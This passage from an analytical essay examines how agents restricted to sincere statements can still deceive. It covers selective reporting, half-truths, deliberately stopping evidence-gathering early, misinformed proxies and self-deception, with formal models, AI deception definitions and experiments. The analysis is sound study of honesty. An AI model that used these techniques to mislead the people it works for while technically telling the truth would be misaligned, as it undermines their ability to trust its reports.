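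The measure of accuracy also matters. Another commenter on Davis's post describes someone searching for an object that is equally likely to lie north, south, east or west. Two thirds of witnesses tell her the truth, and the rest send her in the opposite direction. The object is north, but a hostile witness says "south". Her probability for north rises from 1/4 to 1/3, but her probability for south rises to 2/3, so she walks the wrong way. She is better informed if accuracy is just the probability of the true state. She is worse informed by the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors for all four directions, because her error rises from 0.75 to 0.89. Fallis and Lewis note that philosophers have not agreed on a single correct measure.

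Martínez adds in *Deception as cooperation* that Skyrms's definition counts some perfectly cooperative signalling as deceptive. But these disputes are about deception. Even a flawless definition of a misleading signal would not be enough to identify lies, because a sincere mistake can also mislead.

### When one agent swaps the code

A rule that agents may send only what they believe forbids nothing unless a fixed code links beliefs to signals. Without one, any signal could count as expressing whatever the sender believed at the time. FIPA's definitions rely on messages with agreed contents, and in active inference models the code is an identity mapping that all the sentinels share.

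Suppose ten lookouts guard a camp. An intruder is equally likely to come from the left or the right, and each lookout is right about the side nine times in ten. Their code is to make a high call if they believe "left" and a low call if they believe "right", but one lookout, Dan, privately swaps the calls. He correctly believes that the intruder is on the left and makes the low call. Ben, who is in the camp and trusts the code, lowers his probability for "left" from 0.5 to 0.1. If Dan had followed the code, Ben would have raised it to 0.9.

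Dan's signals still track his beliefs perfectly, since he makes the low call whenever he believes "left" and at no other time. If Ben knew about the swap, he could learn as much from Dan as from anyone else. If all ten lookouts had swapped and Ben knew it, the camp would have a new code. Dan misleads Ben because he uses one code while Ben interprets him by another.

Experience doesn't fully protect Ben if he can't tell who is calling. With one swapper among ten, the calls point to the correct side with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If Ben has learned this figure, Dan's low call still lowers Ben's probability for "left" to 0.18. McWhirter's *Behavioural Deception and Formal Models of Communication* (2016) defines deception relative to the whole population in which signals circulate. On Fallis and Lewis's account of this definition, a sender misuses a signal if receivers who know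 only how the average sender behaves give the true state too low a probability and a false one too high. Dan fits this description, because someone who knew his habits would put "left" at 0.9. If Dan also benefits, McWhirter would call it deception.

Whether Dan has lied depends on what fixes the meaning of his call. If his own use fixes it, his low call means "left", which he believes, so he has not lied. Under the lookouts' common code, the same call means "right", so he has lied and broken the sincerity rule. The common code better fits what people ordinarily mean by lying. If Ana's probability that the talk was good is 0.3 and she tells Ben "0.7", it is hardly a defense that she always subtracts her answers from 1.

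But Dan might have learned the code backwards. He would then think he was telling Ben "left", and he would not be a liar under the traditional definition, since he doesn't believe that what he is saying is false. Sobel's model doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that everybody understands the language.

The common code also depends partly on use. If six of the ten lookouts swapped their calls, a listener who went by experience would start to hear the low call as "left", and the four who kept to the old code would mislead him. For Skyrms and Barrett, the swapped calls could establish a new code if the six wanted the camp to find the intruder, but they would be lies, however common, if the six were helping the intruder.

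The claim that belief-only agents cannot lie is therefore trivial if each sender's own use fixes meaning. It would be equally true of agents under no rule, and it would not help Ben. If a common code fixes meaning, the claim is substantial, but it holds only while an agent cannot change its own side of the code. The sentinels meet this condition because they do not choose their mapping from beliefs to sounds. An agent that could change its mapping could lie again, even if its signals still depended only on its beliefs.

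## Deceiving by choosing which beliefs to send

Even with a shared language, Ana can follow the sincerity rule and still tell Ben that the audience listened closely at the start of his talk while leaving out the two unfavourable signs that followed. The rule applies to each message separately, but Ben's conclusion depends on which messages she chooses to send. A sender that has mixed evidence and can choose what to report can therefore lead a hearer towards a particular conclusion without asserting anything it disbelieves.

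How much Ana can influence Ben depends on how he interprets her choice of which beliefs to send. If he trusts her and treats the remark as all she knows, his probability that the talk was good rises from 0.5 to 0.7, even though hers is 0.3.

Suppose instead that Ben knows her habits. Whenever at least one of the three signs is favourable, she mentions one and leaves out the rest. If none is, she says nothing. Her remark then tells him only that there was at least one favourable sign, which is likely whatever the talk was like:

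If the talk was good: 1 − 0.3³ = 0.973

If the talk was bad: 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657

Ben's probability for "good" becomes 0.973/(0.973 + 0.657), or 0.597.

Ben has reasoned correctly, because 59.7 per cent of the talks after which Ana mentions a favourable sign are good. He even gains by listening to her. Suppose he repeats a talk if he thinks it was probably good and rewrites it otherwise. With no information, he would choose correctly half the time. Ana mentions a favourable sign after 97.3 per cent of good talks and stays silent after 34.3 per cent of bad ones, so by following her he chooses correctly 65.8 per cent of the time. If she told him everything, he would do so 78.4 per cent of the time.

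She has still misled him on this occasion. Her evidence supports 0.3, and she could have passed all of it on, but he ends up with a probability above 0.5. Because he knows her habits, his beliefs are right on average, but he can't tell that she is hiding two bad signs this time.

### Three definitions of deception

Sobel judges a message by comparing it with the others that the sender could have sent. Message m is deceptive in state θ if there is another message n, which does not itself rule out θ, such that:

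beliefs after m = p × (beliefs after n) + (1 − p) × (beliefs that give θ a probability of 0)

where p is less than 1. In other words, m leaves the receiver with the beliefs that n would have produced, diluted with something certainly wrong.

Ana doesn't know for certain how good the talk was, so the natural "state" to use is what she observed, which was exactly one favourable sign. If she had said so, Ben would have given that state a probability of 1. After her actual remark, if Ben knows her habits, he gives it only 0.387 and spreads the rest over two and three favourable signs. Her remark is therefore deceptive, with p equal to 0.387, even though Ben isn't naive. Sobel describes deception informally as deliberate, but his formula doesn't include Ana's intentions.

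Sobel proves that a receiver who ignores the sender cannot be deceived, and that a sender with a finite list of messages always has one that doesn't deceive. The sincerity rule only shortens Ana's list, so she always still has a message that doesn't deceive Ben.

Sobel's definition is very broad. If all three signs had been favourable, Ana's probability would have been 0.927. If she had mentioned only one because she was in a hurry, a trusting Ben would have moved from 0.5 to 0.7. The definition counts her remark as deceptive even though it brought him closer to her view, because she could have brought him closer still. Sobel considers measuring from the receiver's starting point instead, in which case her remark would not be deceptive. He rejects this, partly because a message could then count as deceptive without having influenced anybody.

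Sobel uses a separate term, "damage", for a message that leads the receiver to a worse decision than another message would have. Ana's omission is damaging if the talk was bad and Ben repeats it. The US Federal Trade Commission's guidelines on deceptive practices use similar criteria. Under them, omitting information can be deceptive, but only if it would mislead a reasonable consumer and matters to what the consumer does.

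Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014), in *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, start from the speaker's state of mind. Their logic has FIPA's symbols for belief and intention, B and I, and adds Cᵢⱼσ for "i communicates σ to j". Two of their definitions are short:

Lie: Cᵢⱼσ ∧ Bᵢ¬σ ∧ IᵢBⱼσ

Withholding information: ¬Cᵢⱼσ ∧ Bᵢσ ∧ Iᵢ¬Bⱼσ

Their definition of a lie puts the traditional one into symbols. Withholding information means believing it, not communicating it and intending the hearer not to believe it.

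A half-truth needs two propositions, the statement σ and the false conclusion δ:

Half-truth: Cᵢⱼσ ∧ Bᵢσ ∧ IᵢBⱼσ ∧ ¬BᵢBⱼδ ∧ BᵢBⱼ(σ → δ) ∧ Bᵢ¬δ ∧ ¬Cᵢⱼ¬δ ∧ IᵢBⱼδ

The speaker sincerely communicates σ and wants the hearer to believe it. She also intends him to believe a second statement, δ, which she believes is false. She doesn't think he already believes δ, but she thinks he takes σ to imply it, and she doesn't tell him that δ is false. In Sakama and colleagues' example, a man who hopes to marry his girlfriend tells her that he has a permanent position at a company. He expects her to conclude that he will have a stable income, but he knows that the company is almost bankrupt.

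They prove that if a speaker communicates something and intends the hearer to believe it, the communication is sincere, a lie or "bullshit", their term for asserting something about which one has no belief either way. The sincerity rule excludes lies and bullshit but permits half-truths, which are sincere by definition, and withholding, which involves no message. They also prove that every half-truth involves withholding. For example, the man tells his girlfriend about the job but withholds his belief that his income won't be stable.

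Sakama and colleagues define deception as a dishonest act that succeeds. Ana's remark is a half-truth if she intends Ben to conclude that the talk was good and expects him to do so. If a probability of two thirds is enough for belief, Ana believes that the talk was bad. A trusting Ben now assigns a probability of 0.7 to the talk having been good, so he believes that it was, and she has deceived him. If he assigns 0.597 instead, he has no belief either way and her attempt has failed, even though he is about twice as confident as she is that the talk was good. An all-or-nothing logic of belief cannot represent that shift in his confidence.

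### Deceiving by what one does

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, wanted a definition that would apply to AI systems without assuming that those systems have a theory of mind. They define belief by behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it knew the proposition to be true and would have acted differently had it known it to be false. A signaller then deceives a target about a proposition if three conditions hold:

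1. The signaller intends to bring about the target's decision.
2. The target believes the proposition, and it is false.
3. The signaller doesn't believe it.

Their main example is a war game without words. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1. It knows which, but the target doesn't. The signaller either defends its position or retreats, and the target sees this and decides whether to attack. The target gets 1 point for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone, and nothing otherwise. The signaller gets 2 points if the target doesn't attack. It also gets 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

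In one equilibrium, the signaller always defends and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak signaller would rather retreat, but the target would then attack, leaving the signaller with 1 point instead of the 2 it gets by defending. The target learns nothing from a defence, because both types defend. It still believes the signaller is strong with probability 0.9, so it expects 0.9 points from holding back and 0.1 from attacking, and it never attacks. One time in ten, it spares a weak signaller that it would have attacked had it known the signaller was weak.

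Ward and colleagues conclude that the weak signaller deceives the target. The target acts as though it knew the signaller was strong, and it would have attacked if it had known the signaller was weak. The signaller defends to prevent the attack. The signaller would defend whether it was strong or weak, so by the behavioural test it doesn't believe that it is strong.

The sincerity rule cannot prevent this, because the signaller asserts nothing. Whether the example counts as deception also depends on the definition. The target assigns "strong" a probability of 0.9 both before and after the signaller acts, so the defence is not misleading in Skyrms's sense, which requires a change in probabilities. The defence is deceptive in Sobel's sense if a retreat would have convinced the target that the signaller was weak.

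Ward and colleagues also don't count honest accidents as deception. In one of their cases, a submarine's crew truthfully signals the location of a minefield, but noise garbles the message and the other crew forms a false belief. In another, a tennis umpire whose eyesight is 99 per cent accurate sincerely calls a ball in when it was out. Neither deceives anybody, because the first crew didn't intend to cause a false belief and the umpire believed the call was right. Ana would be like the umpire if the talk was good but the signs happened to be bad, and she told Ben all of them.

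By this definition, if Ben knows Ana's habits and decides to repeat his talk, he "believes" that it was good, because he acts as he would if he were certain. A belief of 0.597 counts the same as one of 0.7. Ana has deceived him if she wanted him to repeat the talk and it was bad, but not if it was good, even if she was trying to deceive him. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that a graded measure of belief might be more precise, and that behaviour doesn't always reveal what an agent believes or intends.

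### Selecting, blurring and implying

A sincere reporter can mislead an audience more over a long series of observations than Ana can with three. The blog post *Algorithms of Deception!* illustrates this with short programs. The world produces the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 3/16 and 1/16. A "reporter" program passes on the numbers it receives, and an "audience" program estimates the probabilities from the reports.

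One reporter passes on every 4 it observes but only a fifth of the other numbers. In 1,600 observations, it sees about 100 fours and reports them all, and it sees about 1,500 other numbers and reports about 300 of them. Every report is accurate, but the audience sees 100 fours in 400 reports and estimates their probability at 0.25, four times the true figure.

Another reporter leaves nothing out but describes every 1 and every 4 as "one or four". The audience divides these reports equally between the two numbers and gives each a probability of about 0.28. The true probabilities are 0.5 for a 1 and 0.0625 for a 4.

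A commenter on the post suggests that the two methods are really the same, because each reporter gives only part of the evidence. But an audience that knows about the selective reporter can count each reported 1, 2 or 3 five times and recover the true probabilities. Knowing about the blurred category doesn't help in the same way, because the reports don't distinguish a 1 from a 4.

According to the post, deception is communication that systematically makes the listener's predictions less accurate, whether or not anyone intends it. Sakama and colleagues would look for an intention before calling either program dishonest.

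Speakers can be vague in the same way in ordinary speech, for example by saying only that it is wet during a downpour. If 40 per cent of days are drizzly and 10 per cent bring a downpour, a listener who takes the statement literally gives drizzle a probability of 0.8 and a downpour 0.2, and picks up a light jacket. Sobel proves that a literal-minded listener who hears a lie gives the true state a probability of 0, whereas a true but incomplete statement always leaves it some probability. A well-informed speaker's sincerity therefore limits how wrong such a listener can be.

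Most listeners go beyond the literal meaning, though, and then the limit disappears. If the listener reasons that anybody would mention a downpour, he will infer from "it is wet" that there isn't one. *Deceptive Communication* (Alempaki, Burdea and Read, 2021) gives the example of an employee who asks his manager about his request for promotion. The board has already turned it down, but the manager doesn't want him to leave, so she tells him that promotions will be discussed at the next board meeting. This is true, but his won't be among them. He assumes that it will, since otherwise the remark would be irrelevant to his question.

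Under the sincerity rule the manager could also change the subject to his holiday plans, but she could not say that she has no idea what the board intends, because she knows. People who word their statements carefully seem to draw the line in the same place. After his relationship with Monica Lewinsky had ended, Bill Clinton said, in the present tense, that "there is no improper relationship". He later explained that he chose these words because he didn't want to lie.

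Todd Rogers, Richard Zeckhauser and colleagues use the term "paltering" for deceiving with truthful statements. According to Sobel, they document it in everyday life and in the laboratory.

### Why a suspicious hearer might learn everything anyway

Ben can take into account that Ana chose which beliefs to send. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, whose disclosure games Sobel draws on, argued that a sender who cannot lie will end up revealing everything, a process economists call "unravelling".

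Suppose Ben knows that Ana saw three signs and that she wants him to think as well of the talk as possible. Suppose also, for now, that she must either report all three signs or say nothing. Her probability that the talk was good would be 0.927 after three favourable signs, 0.7 after two, 0.3 after one and 0.073 after none.

If Ana always said nothing, her silence would leave Ben's probability at 0.5. But with two or three favourable signs she could raise it by speaking, so she would. Ben would then infer from silence that she had seen at most one favourable sign, and lower his probability to 0.216. With exactly one favourable sign, Ana could raise that to 0.3 by reporting everything, so she would speak in that case too. She would then stay silent only when she had no favourable signs, and Ben would learn as much from her silence as from a full report.

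Partial reports unravel in the same way. If Ana mentions one favourable sign, Ben reasons that she would have mentioned a second if she had seen one. He concludes that the other signs were unfavourable and arrives at 0.3, which is Ana's own probability. The earlier figure of 0.597 rests on the assumption that Ana mentions only one favourable sign even when she has seen three, but someone trying to make the talk look good would mention all three.

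This reasoning depends on several assumptions. If they always held, the sincerity rule would be as good as a rule requiring full disclosure, but Ana can mislead Ben when one of them fails.

The most important is that Ben knows how much Ana has seen. Suppose that half the time a phone call takes her out of the room just after the opening. When she says only that people listened closely at the start, Ben can't tell whether she missed the rest or is hiding two bad signs. Both are possible, so his odds are:

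(0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3²) ÷ (0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7²) = 0.763 ÷ 0.447 = 1.71

This corresponds to a probability of 0.63. An Ana who saw everything and believes 0.3 can pass for an Ana who took the call. More generally, Sobel says that partial disclosure may be the only equilibrium when the players don't all know that the sender is informed.

But the sincerity rule gives Ben some protection that the standard disclosure game doesn't. In that game the sender's messages are about the state of the world, while under the sincerity rule Ana can also describe her own evidence. She can add "that's all I saw" if she took the call, but not if she stayed. If Ben knows this, he will notice when she doesn't add it and will return to 0.3. Ana can still hide what she saw only if she has no way to describe her evidence, as might be true of a program with a small fixed vocabulary, or if Ben doesn't know that she has to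 follow the rule.

Unravelling also requires that speaking take no time or effort. When Sally in FIPA's example doesn't tell Harry whether it is raining, she may be hiding something or she may be busy. The more often people stay silent for innocent reasons, the less Harry can conclude from her silence.

A sender with good news must also gain by sharing it, and in the war game it doesn't. If the signaller could speak under the sincerity rule, only a strong signaller could announce that it is strong. But the target already leaves alone anyone who defends, so a strong signaller has no reason to say so. If strong signallers usually keep quiet, the target has no reason to suspect that a quiet one is weak, and the weak signaller is safe.

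Ben must also know which way Ana is biased. If she might be a rival who wants him to rewrite a good talk, he can't assume that whatever she leaves out is unfavourable. Sobel describes a cheap-talk model by John Morgan and Phillip Stocken in which some senders share the receiver's interests and others want to raise his estimate. The unbiased senders make the messages more credible, which gives the biased ones more opportunity to deceive.

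### What people do when they can mislead without lying

The argument also depends on hearers being suspicious enough, which experiments give reason to doubt. Alempaki and colleagues tested both senders and receivers in three experiments with 3,615 participants. A wheel with 11 red and 9 blue segments selected one segment at random. The sender could see the colours of only 14 of the 20 segments. The receiver saw nothing and had to guess the selected segment's colour after getting a message from the sender. He earned £2 for a correct guess and £1 for a wrong one. The sender earned £2 if he guessed red and £1 if he guessed blue, whatever the actual colour.

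A sender therefore had a reason to deceive only when she saw a blue segment, and this was the only time she chose the message. Every sender could tell the truth. Each also had one deceptive alternative, which depended on her group:

- a direct lie, "The segment is RED"
- feigned ignorance, "I don't know the colour of the segment"
- a partial truth, "The segment was more likely to be RED than BLUE"
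- silence.

The partial truth accurately described the wheel before the spin. In the three groups without the direct lie, a sender who hadn't seen the colour automatically sent the same evasive message, so a receiver could not tell whether the sender was being evasive or didn't know the colour.

In Alempaki and colleagues' first experiment, with 1,210 senders, people were least willing to deceive when they had to lie directly. Compared with direct lying, the partial truth raised the rate of deception by 13 percentage points and silence by 12.5, after adjustment for the senders' beliefs and backgrounds. Feigned ignorance raised it by only 3.6 points, which could be due to chance. The three evasions did not differ significantly from one another in simple comparisons.

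The senders preferred evasion even though, if anything, they thought a direct lie was more likely to make the receiver guess red. They preferred it partly because it was deniable. In a second experiment, the senders knew that the receiver would later find out whether they had seen the colour, and the gap between evasion and direct lying narrowed. They still deceived significantly more often with the partial truth than with the direct lie.

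The sincerity rule would forbid the direct lie and feigned ignorance, because the sender knows both are false. It would allow the partial truth and silence. People in the first experiment used these two methods significantly more readily than lying, so to that extent the rule forbids what many people are already reluctant to do.

Ruling out direct lies would still have helped the receivers. In the third experiment, direct lies persuaded the most receivers to guess red, followed by partial truths, which were more persuasive than feigned ignorance and silence. Yet the receivers estimated that senders were equally likely to deceive whichever message was available. Alempaki and colleagues conclude that the receivers took the messages at face value and followed whichever pointed most clearly to an answer.

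A more careful receiver would have worked out when to trust the partial truth. Of the six hidden segments, five were red and one was blue. Eight of the visible segments were blue. If half the senders who saw blue sent the partial truth, it would come from five red segments and five blue ones on average, and wouldn't help the receiver guess the color. Red is the better guess only if fewer than half of those senders send it.

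Sakama and colleagues recommend that an agent with a goal prefer a half-truth to withholding information, withholding to bullshit, and bullshit to a lie. They argue that a half-truth at least communicates something the speaker believes, and that someone caught telling half-truths may still be trusted not to lie. In the experiment, however, partial truths misled more receivers than silence did, so a ranking based on harm to hearers might put withholding first.

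The stakes were small and each pair interacted only once, so the percentages may not carry over to business or politics. But the preference for evasion also appears elsewhere. Alempaki and colleagues cite a study of a television game show by Uyanga Turmunkh and colleagues, who argue that many players planning to betray their partners made evasive statements instead of directly promising to cooperate. Frederick Schauer and Richard Zeckhauser have argued that because paltering is easy to deny, the penalties should be correspondingly large when somebody proves it.

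Artificial agents can also learn to be selective. Sakama and colleagues mention an experiment in which robots competing for food learned to conceal information about it. They also describe work by Iyad Rahwan and colleagues on formal debates in which agents can hide arguments or lie about them. That work identifies when telling the truth is still each agent's best strategy. This approach leaves agents free to choose what to share but changes what they gain from being selective.

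### What the stricter rules close off

If Ben asks whether the talk was good, the full-answer rule deals with Ana's omission, because it no longer matters which signs she would rather have mentioned. She also can't give a vague answer or rely on an implication. The manager would have to state her probability that the board will approve the promotion, and the sender in the experiment would have to state a probability of 0 for red. The audience in *Algorithms of Deception!* could ask whether a particular "one or four" was a 4.

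The rule is less effective if Ben asks only whether people listened at the start. Ana says that they did, and he raises his credence to 0.7, which is the correct response to a single favourable sign that he chose to ask about. Ana didn't choose the evidence, but she can see that he has misunderstood how the talk went, and she doesn't have to correct him. Sobel's definition would count her failure to add anything as deceptive if she was free to say more. She might also influence what he asks. If she remarks on how attentive the front row looked, he may ask about it.

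The broadcast rule removes even this choice if the quality of the talk is on the list of topics. Ana then has no alternative message on that topic. Sobel's definition of deception depends on alternatives, so her broadcast cannot be deceptive in his sense, even if it leaves Ben with a less accurate belief, for instance because he counts a shared prior twice.

In the war game, broadcasting the signaller's strength would end the deception. The target would attack every weak signaller, raising its own average score from 0.9 to 1. The signaller's average over both types would fall from 2.9 to 2.8, because a weak signaller would retreat, be attacked and score 1 instead of 2. The full-answer rule would have the same effect if the target thought to ask.

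If the list covered only the weather, the weak signaller could keep defending and the target would keep sparing it. Whoever writes the list decides how much deception is still possible. A list that included every belief might prevent this deception, but it would also expose confidential information and prevent agents from declining to answer out of kindness. On topics left off the list, Ana can still mislead Ben through actions such as loudly applauding a talk she thinks was bad. Even with a complete list, Ana would transmit only the beliefs she has, and she has some choice about what to learn.

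## Changing what the sender believes before it speaks

None of the three rules covers how the sender forms its beliefs. Even the sentinels in Friston and colleagues' simulation, which can't choose their calls, choose where to look. If an agent benefits when others believe something, but can't say it without believing it, the agent benefits from coming to believe it too.

Christiano (2016), in *If we can't lie to others, we will lie to ourselves*, thinks people already do this. He argues that a strong desire to look good, combined with a limited ability to lie, can explain many apparent cognitive biases, and that tracking reality may not be the main purpose of our conscious beliefs. If he is right, a belief-only rule could move dishonesty from what agents say to how they form their beliefs.

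This could happen in at least three ways. Ana could choose which evidence to collect, she could misjudge or forget the evidence she has, or she could let someone who knows less speak for her.

### Choosing what to learn

Suppose Ben will repeat his talk at a conference if he thinks the probability that the talk was good is at least 0.6. Ana is going to the conference and would like his company. He will ask for her opinion, she must report her posterior, and he will adopt it.

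If Ana updates correctly, she can't expect the evidence to move her belief the way she wants. She starts at 0.5, and the first sign is equally likely to take her up to 0.7 or down to 0.3, so her average belief afterwards is still 0.5. The same is true of any evidence:

Σ P(evidence) × P(good given the evidence) = Σ P(good and the evidence) = P(good)

The sums run over everything she might observe. If she expected to be more confident, on average, after observing, she should already be more confident.

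But Ben's decision depends on whether her posterior reaches 0.6, not on its average. If Ana always watches for all three signs, it does so when at least two are favourable, which has a probability of 0.5. Now suppose she walks out as soon as her posterior is at least 0.6. There are two ways for that to happen:

Favourable first sign: 0.5

Unfavourable first sign, then two favourable ones: 0.5 × (0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3²) = 0.105

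Ben therefore goes to the conference with probability 0.605 instead of 0.5. Ana's posterior is 0.7 in both cases. Of the talks for which she reports 0.7, 70 per cent are good, so Ben has no reason to discount her figure, even if he knows why she left.

She gains by leaving once her belief reaches 0.7. Three favourable signs would have taken it to 0.927, far higher than Ben requires, and by staying she would have risked seeing two bad signs after a good opening. Ben does worse, because he now repeats 36.3 per cent of his bad talks, compared with 21.6 per cent if she always stays to the end.

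### How far a sender can take this

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies a sender who can design any investigation but must report the result honestly. In the paper's example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict whether or not the defendant is guilty. The defendant is guilty with probability 0.3, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The judge always acquits if there is no investigation, and convicts 30 per cent of the time if the investigation is perfect.

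The prosecutor's best investigation incriminates every guilty defendant and three sevenths of innocent ones. The probability of an incriminating result is 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. After such a result, the probability of guilt is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60 per cent of defendants although she knows that only 30 per cent are guilty and knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

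Ana's equivalent would be a review that always praises a good talk and praises a bad one two times in three. Praise would put Ben's probability that the talk is good at exactly 0.6, and he would receive it with probability 0.5/0.6, or 0.833. No honest investigation can get him to 0.6 more often, because his average posterior has to stay at 0.5.

Kamenica and Gentzkow's sender chooses the whole investigation in advance. *A Theory of Influence* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2005) shows that a sender can also influence others just by choosing when to stop investigating. In its model, a leader collects public evidence one piece at a time and decides when to end the search, as a committee chair does by calling a vote. If Ana could keep collecting signs for as long as she liked, each with 0.7 accuracy, her belief would reach 0.7 with probability 0.5/0.7, or 0.714. If each sign were so weak that she could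 stop almost exactly at 0.6, her probability of reaching 0.6 would approach the 0.833 limit.

Ana gains nothing if Ben's response is proportional to his belief, for example if he rehearses longer the better he thinks his talk was, because higher and lower posteriors then cancel out. If Ben already put the probability at 0.65, he would go to the conference anyway, so Ana would do best not to attend his talk.

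Suspicion protects Ben much less when Ana avoids evidence than when she hides evidence she already has, because he learns nothing about an ending from her silence if she didn't see it. Brocas and Carrillo find that letting the leader search in private and then decide what to reveal makes no difference, provided that the evidence is verifiable. As in other disclosure games, withholding evidence fails because the listener assumes the worst about anything withheld, but the leader still gains by not looking.

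Nobody lies here. It isn't deception by Sobel's definition either, because Ana has no other message that would tell Ben more about the talk. Ben comes to believe what she believes, and for the same reason.

Ben may still be wrong about how much evidence Ana saw. Her posterior of 0.7 could rest on one sign or on three, which matters if he can look further. If she leaves after one favourable sign, there is a 0.21 probability that the next two would have lowered her posterior to 0.3. If Ben knew she had left, he might watch a recording of the rest. Under the full-answer rule, he can find out how long she stayed, but only if he thinks to ask.

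### Forgetting the bad signs

Suppose instead that Ana stays to the end, but by the time Ben asks for her opinion she has forgotten every unfavourable sign and doesn't realise it. Her belief is 0.5 if she saw no favourable signs, 0.7 if she saw one, 0.845 if she saw two and 0.927 if she saw three. Ben will go to the conference if there was at least one favourable sign, which has a probability of 0.815. Ana's average posterior is about 0.75, whereas correct updating from 0.5 would give an average of 0.5.

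Her reports are also wrong in a way they weren't when she left early. When exactly one sign was favourable, she says 0.7, but only 30 per cent of those talks are good. This misleads a trusting Ben as badly as if she had remembered the bad signs and left them out. The full-answer rule would have stopped her from leaving them out, but it can't correct a belief she sincerely holds.

Ben can defend against this kind of error more easily than early stopping if he knows about it. From "0.7" he can infer one favourable sign and two unfavourable ones, and return to 0.3. Ana could make the same correction if she knew that she forgets unfavourable signs, because she would treat remembering only one favourable sign as a warning. Her bias can therefore persist only if she is unaware of it or fails to allow for it.

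Ana doesn't lie to Ben, since she believes what she tells him. Whether she deceives him depends on how she came to forget. If she threw away her notes on the bad signs so that she could later give him a sincere, glowing report, she intended to mislead him when she threw them away. If she just tends to forget bad things about her friends, most philosophers would call it an honest mistake. *Algorithms of Deception!* would count both cases as deception, because both systematically make Ben's predictions less accurate.

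### Sending a misinformed messenger

Ana could also leave her own beliefs unchanged and let someone else speak. Suppose she watches the whole talk and arrives at 0.3, while Carla sees only the opening and arrives at 0.7. Ana suggests that Ben ask Carla. Carla tells him 0.7, as any of the three rules would require.

Carla neither lies nor deceives. Ana hasn't lied either, because she has made no claim about the talk. But she meant Ben to rely on a figure she knew was out of date, so she has deceived him if he now believes the talk was good and it wasn't. FIPA's rules for proxy messages stop Ana from getting Carla to assert something Carla disbelieves, but they would not prevent this, because Carla believes everything she says.

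If Ana must also follow the sincerity rule, she can't misinform Carla by lying to her. But she can choose what Carla sees, or choose among colleagues who have seen different things. If she sends Ben a colleague who noticed only a favourable sign, the effect on him is the same as if she had mentioned only that sign herself.

The same thing can happen inside an organisation, or between programs with the same owner. A company could store all its test results in one program and give only the favourable ones to a second program that answers customers. Whether the company has broken a sincerity rule depends on whether the "sender" is the program that answers or the company as a whole.

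### Self-deception as a way of deceiving others

The biologist Robert Trivers suggested in 1976 that something similar happens within a single mind. If animals gain by deceiving one another, natural selection will favour those that can spot deception. That in turn favours deceivers who don't know they are deceiving, because they don't give themselves away. Von Hippel and Trivers (2011) developed this into a general theory in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*. They argue that self-deception evolved because it lets people avoid the cues that might reveal conscious deception. It also spares them the mental effort of keeping both the truth and the false story in mind.

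This would matter a great deal for belief-only communication. Lying is easier than self-deception, but people may deceive themselves instead because others might catch them in a lie. An agent under a strict sincerity rule doesn't have the option of lying.

One objection is that much of what people call self-deception is just error. To deceive yourself in the full sense, you need both an accurate and an inaccurate representation, and someone who is overconfident has only the inaccurate one. If Ana has only a mistaken belief, a belief-only rule makes her report it. If she also has an accurate belief that she isn't conscious of, the rule has to specify which of the two counts as "her belief", and a rule that accepts the conscious one gives her the same freedom as a company with a badly informed sales program.

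Critics also ask why evolution would favor self-deception, since false beliefs lead to bad decisions and suppressing the blushing and fidgeting might have done less harm. Another proposed benefit of self-deception, that it motivates people to attempt difficult things, doesn't seem to require false beliefs. Somebody who needs to be bolder can attempt something with a 0.3 probability of success without first persuading himself that the probability is 0.7.

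The theory also needed evidence that believing a claim makes people better at convincing others. *Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others* (Lamba and Nityananda, 2014) found that observers overrated overconfident people and underrated underconfident ones. This correlation fits the theory but doesn't show that overconfidence caused the higher ratings. Overconfident people may differ in other ways that impress observers, or they may have become overconfident because others overrated them.

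### An experiment with job interviews

Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, tested both parts of the theory, that the prospect of persuading others makes people more confident and that confidence makes them more persuasive. In their main experiment, 288 people in Munich took an intelligence test in groups of four. The researchers then told half of them, the "contestants", that they could earn €15 by convincing "employers" in short face-to-face interviews that they had scored in the top two of their group. The other half did not yet know about the interviews.

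Everyone then privately stated the probability that they were in the top two. The researchers promised that nobody else in the experiment would see the answer, and used a payment scheme under which people did best by stating what they really believed. Contestants gave an average of 62.0 per cent and the others 57.8 per cent. Since two of every four people are in the top two, an accurate average would have been 50 per cent in both groups.

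The difference of 4.2 points was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), and it loses significance without one very pessimistic person in the control group. But the researchers repeated this stage with 400 new participants and found a larger difference of 6.4 points (60.8 per cent against 54.4, p = 0.006).

The contestants had received no new evidence about their scores, only a reason to want high ones. Because the researchers split people into two halves at random, correct updating can't explain a difference in average confidence between the halves. The result looks more like Ana forgetting the bad signs than like Ana leaving early.

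To test whether confidence persuades, the researchers gave each contestant a hint about the result. A computer drew a ball that was black with probability 0.75 if the contestant was in the top two and 0.25 if not, so luck alone made some people more or less confident. Each contestant then sat down with four employers in turn and told each one, in a single sentence, the probability that he or she was in the top two. Contestants could state any number. The employers, who came from the control group, had a financial incentive to judge them accurately.

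Each extra percentage point of private confidence raised an employer's estimate by about 0.32 points. The effect fell only to 0.29 when the researchers controlled for the number the contestant had stated, so some of it must have come through tone, face or posture. This supports Trivers's idea that real confidence is hard to fake.

The benefit to an individual seems to have been small. If the prospect of an interview adds four to six points of confidence, and each point raises an employer's estimate by 0.32, the estimate goes up by one or two points. In another version, employers first took a short tutorial in spotting lies. Private confidence then had no clear effect on their estimates, and actual performance had a much larger effect than before. However, very few contestants in that version happened to draw a misleading ball, and Schwardmann and van der Weele warn that the result is hard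 to interpret.

### Later evidence and challenges

Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020), including von Hippel, also found that people were more likely to overestimate their performance when they expected to have to persuade others, and that the extra confidence made them more persuasive. In an added stage, participants could gather information about how they had done, and they searched in a way that was likely to bring good news. This would not have reduced their average accuracy if they had allowed for the bias, as Ana does when she leaves early and says 0.7 rather than 0.9.

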